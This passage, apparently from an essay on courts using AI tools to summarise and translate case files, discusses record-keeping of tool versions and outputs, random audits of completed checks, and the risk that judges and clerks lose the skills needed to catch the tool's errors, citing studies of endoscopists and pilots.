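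The entry on the order of work is useful because her first impression of the man came from a death threat he never made. An appeal court that knows this can examine her finding about Tuesday more closely. It may also notice that the instruction asked the tool to find threats, which could have made the tool more likely to report one. The list of what nobody checked is uncomfortable to write, but the defence can use it to decide what to examine.

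The court should keep the tool's output as well as the version number, because a language model may produce a different output when run again, and the supplier may have withdrawn that version by the time of an appeal. The court should also require a recorded reason for accepting the tool's output on a disputed point, as well as for rejecting it, so that accepting it is not the easier choice.

Software can record the versions, input and output automatically. People have to write the rest, and even one minute for each of the 30,000 debt requests in Los Angeles would add 500 hours a year. A short record is enough for routine cases, and the court can reserve the full version for cases that depend on disputed facts, intent or meaning.

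A completed form does not prove that anyone did the checks, so an auditor should repeat some of them on a random sample of cases, for instance by asking a second interpreter to translate the messages. Judges will also want to keep their deliberations private. The record can keep the adjudicator's provisional notes sealed while letting the parties see the translation, the summary and what the court did to verify them, even where no rule requires disclosure.

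### Losing the ability to check

People who rely on a tool may lose the skill they need to notice its mistakes. The clearest evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths. The doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients in the months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it afterwards. The study did not assign patients at random, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the fall.

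Some skills last better than others when people rely on automation. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a simulator with some of the automation switched off. Their hand control and instrument scanning were rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display.

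There seems to be no similar study of judges. If they resemble the pilots, a judge who has used AI summaries for years might still write a good judgment but find it harder to build a chronology from a raw file or notice that a document is missing. An adjudicator who no longer knows how to read a file without a summary can't check the summary. Not every lost skill matters, though, and few courts would want judges to go back to searching printed digests of case law.

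A court can guard against this by having each reviewer handle some cases without AI, which would also let the court check whether the tool still improves their work. If Los Angeles did this with one request in ten, it would add only about 75 hours of work a year, judging by the student times. New clerks should do many more cases this way, because they are still learning how to read a file.
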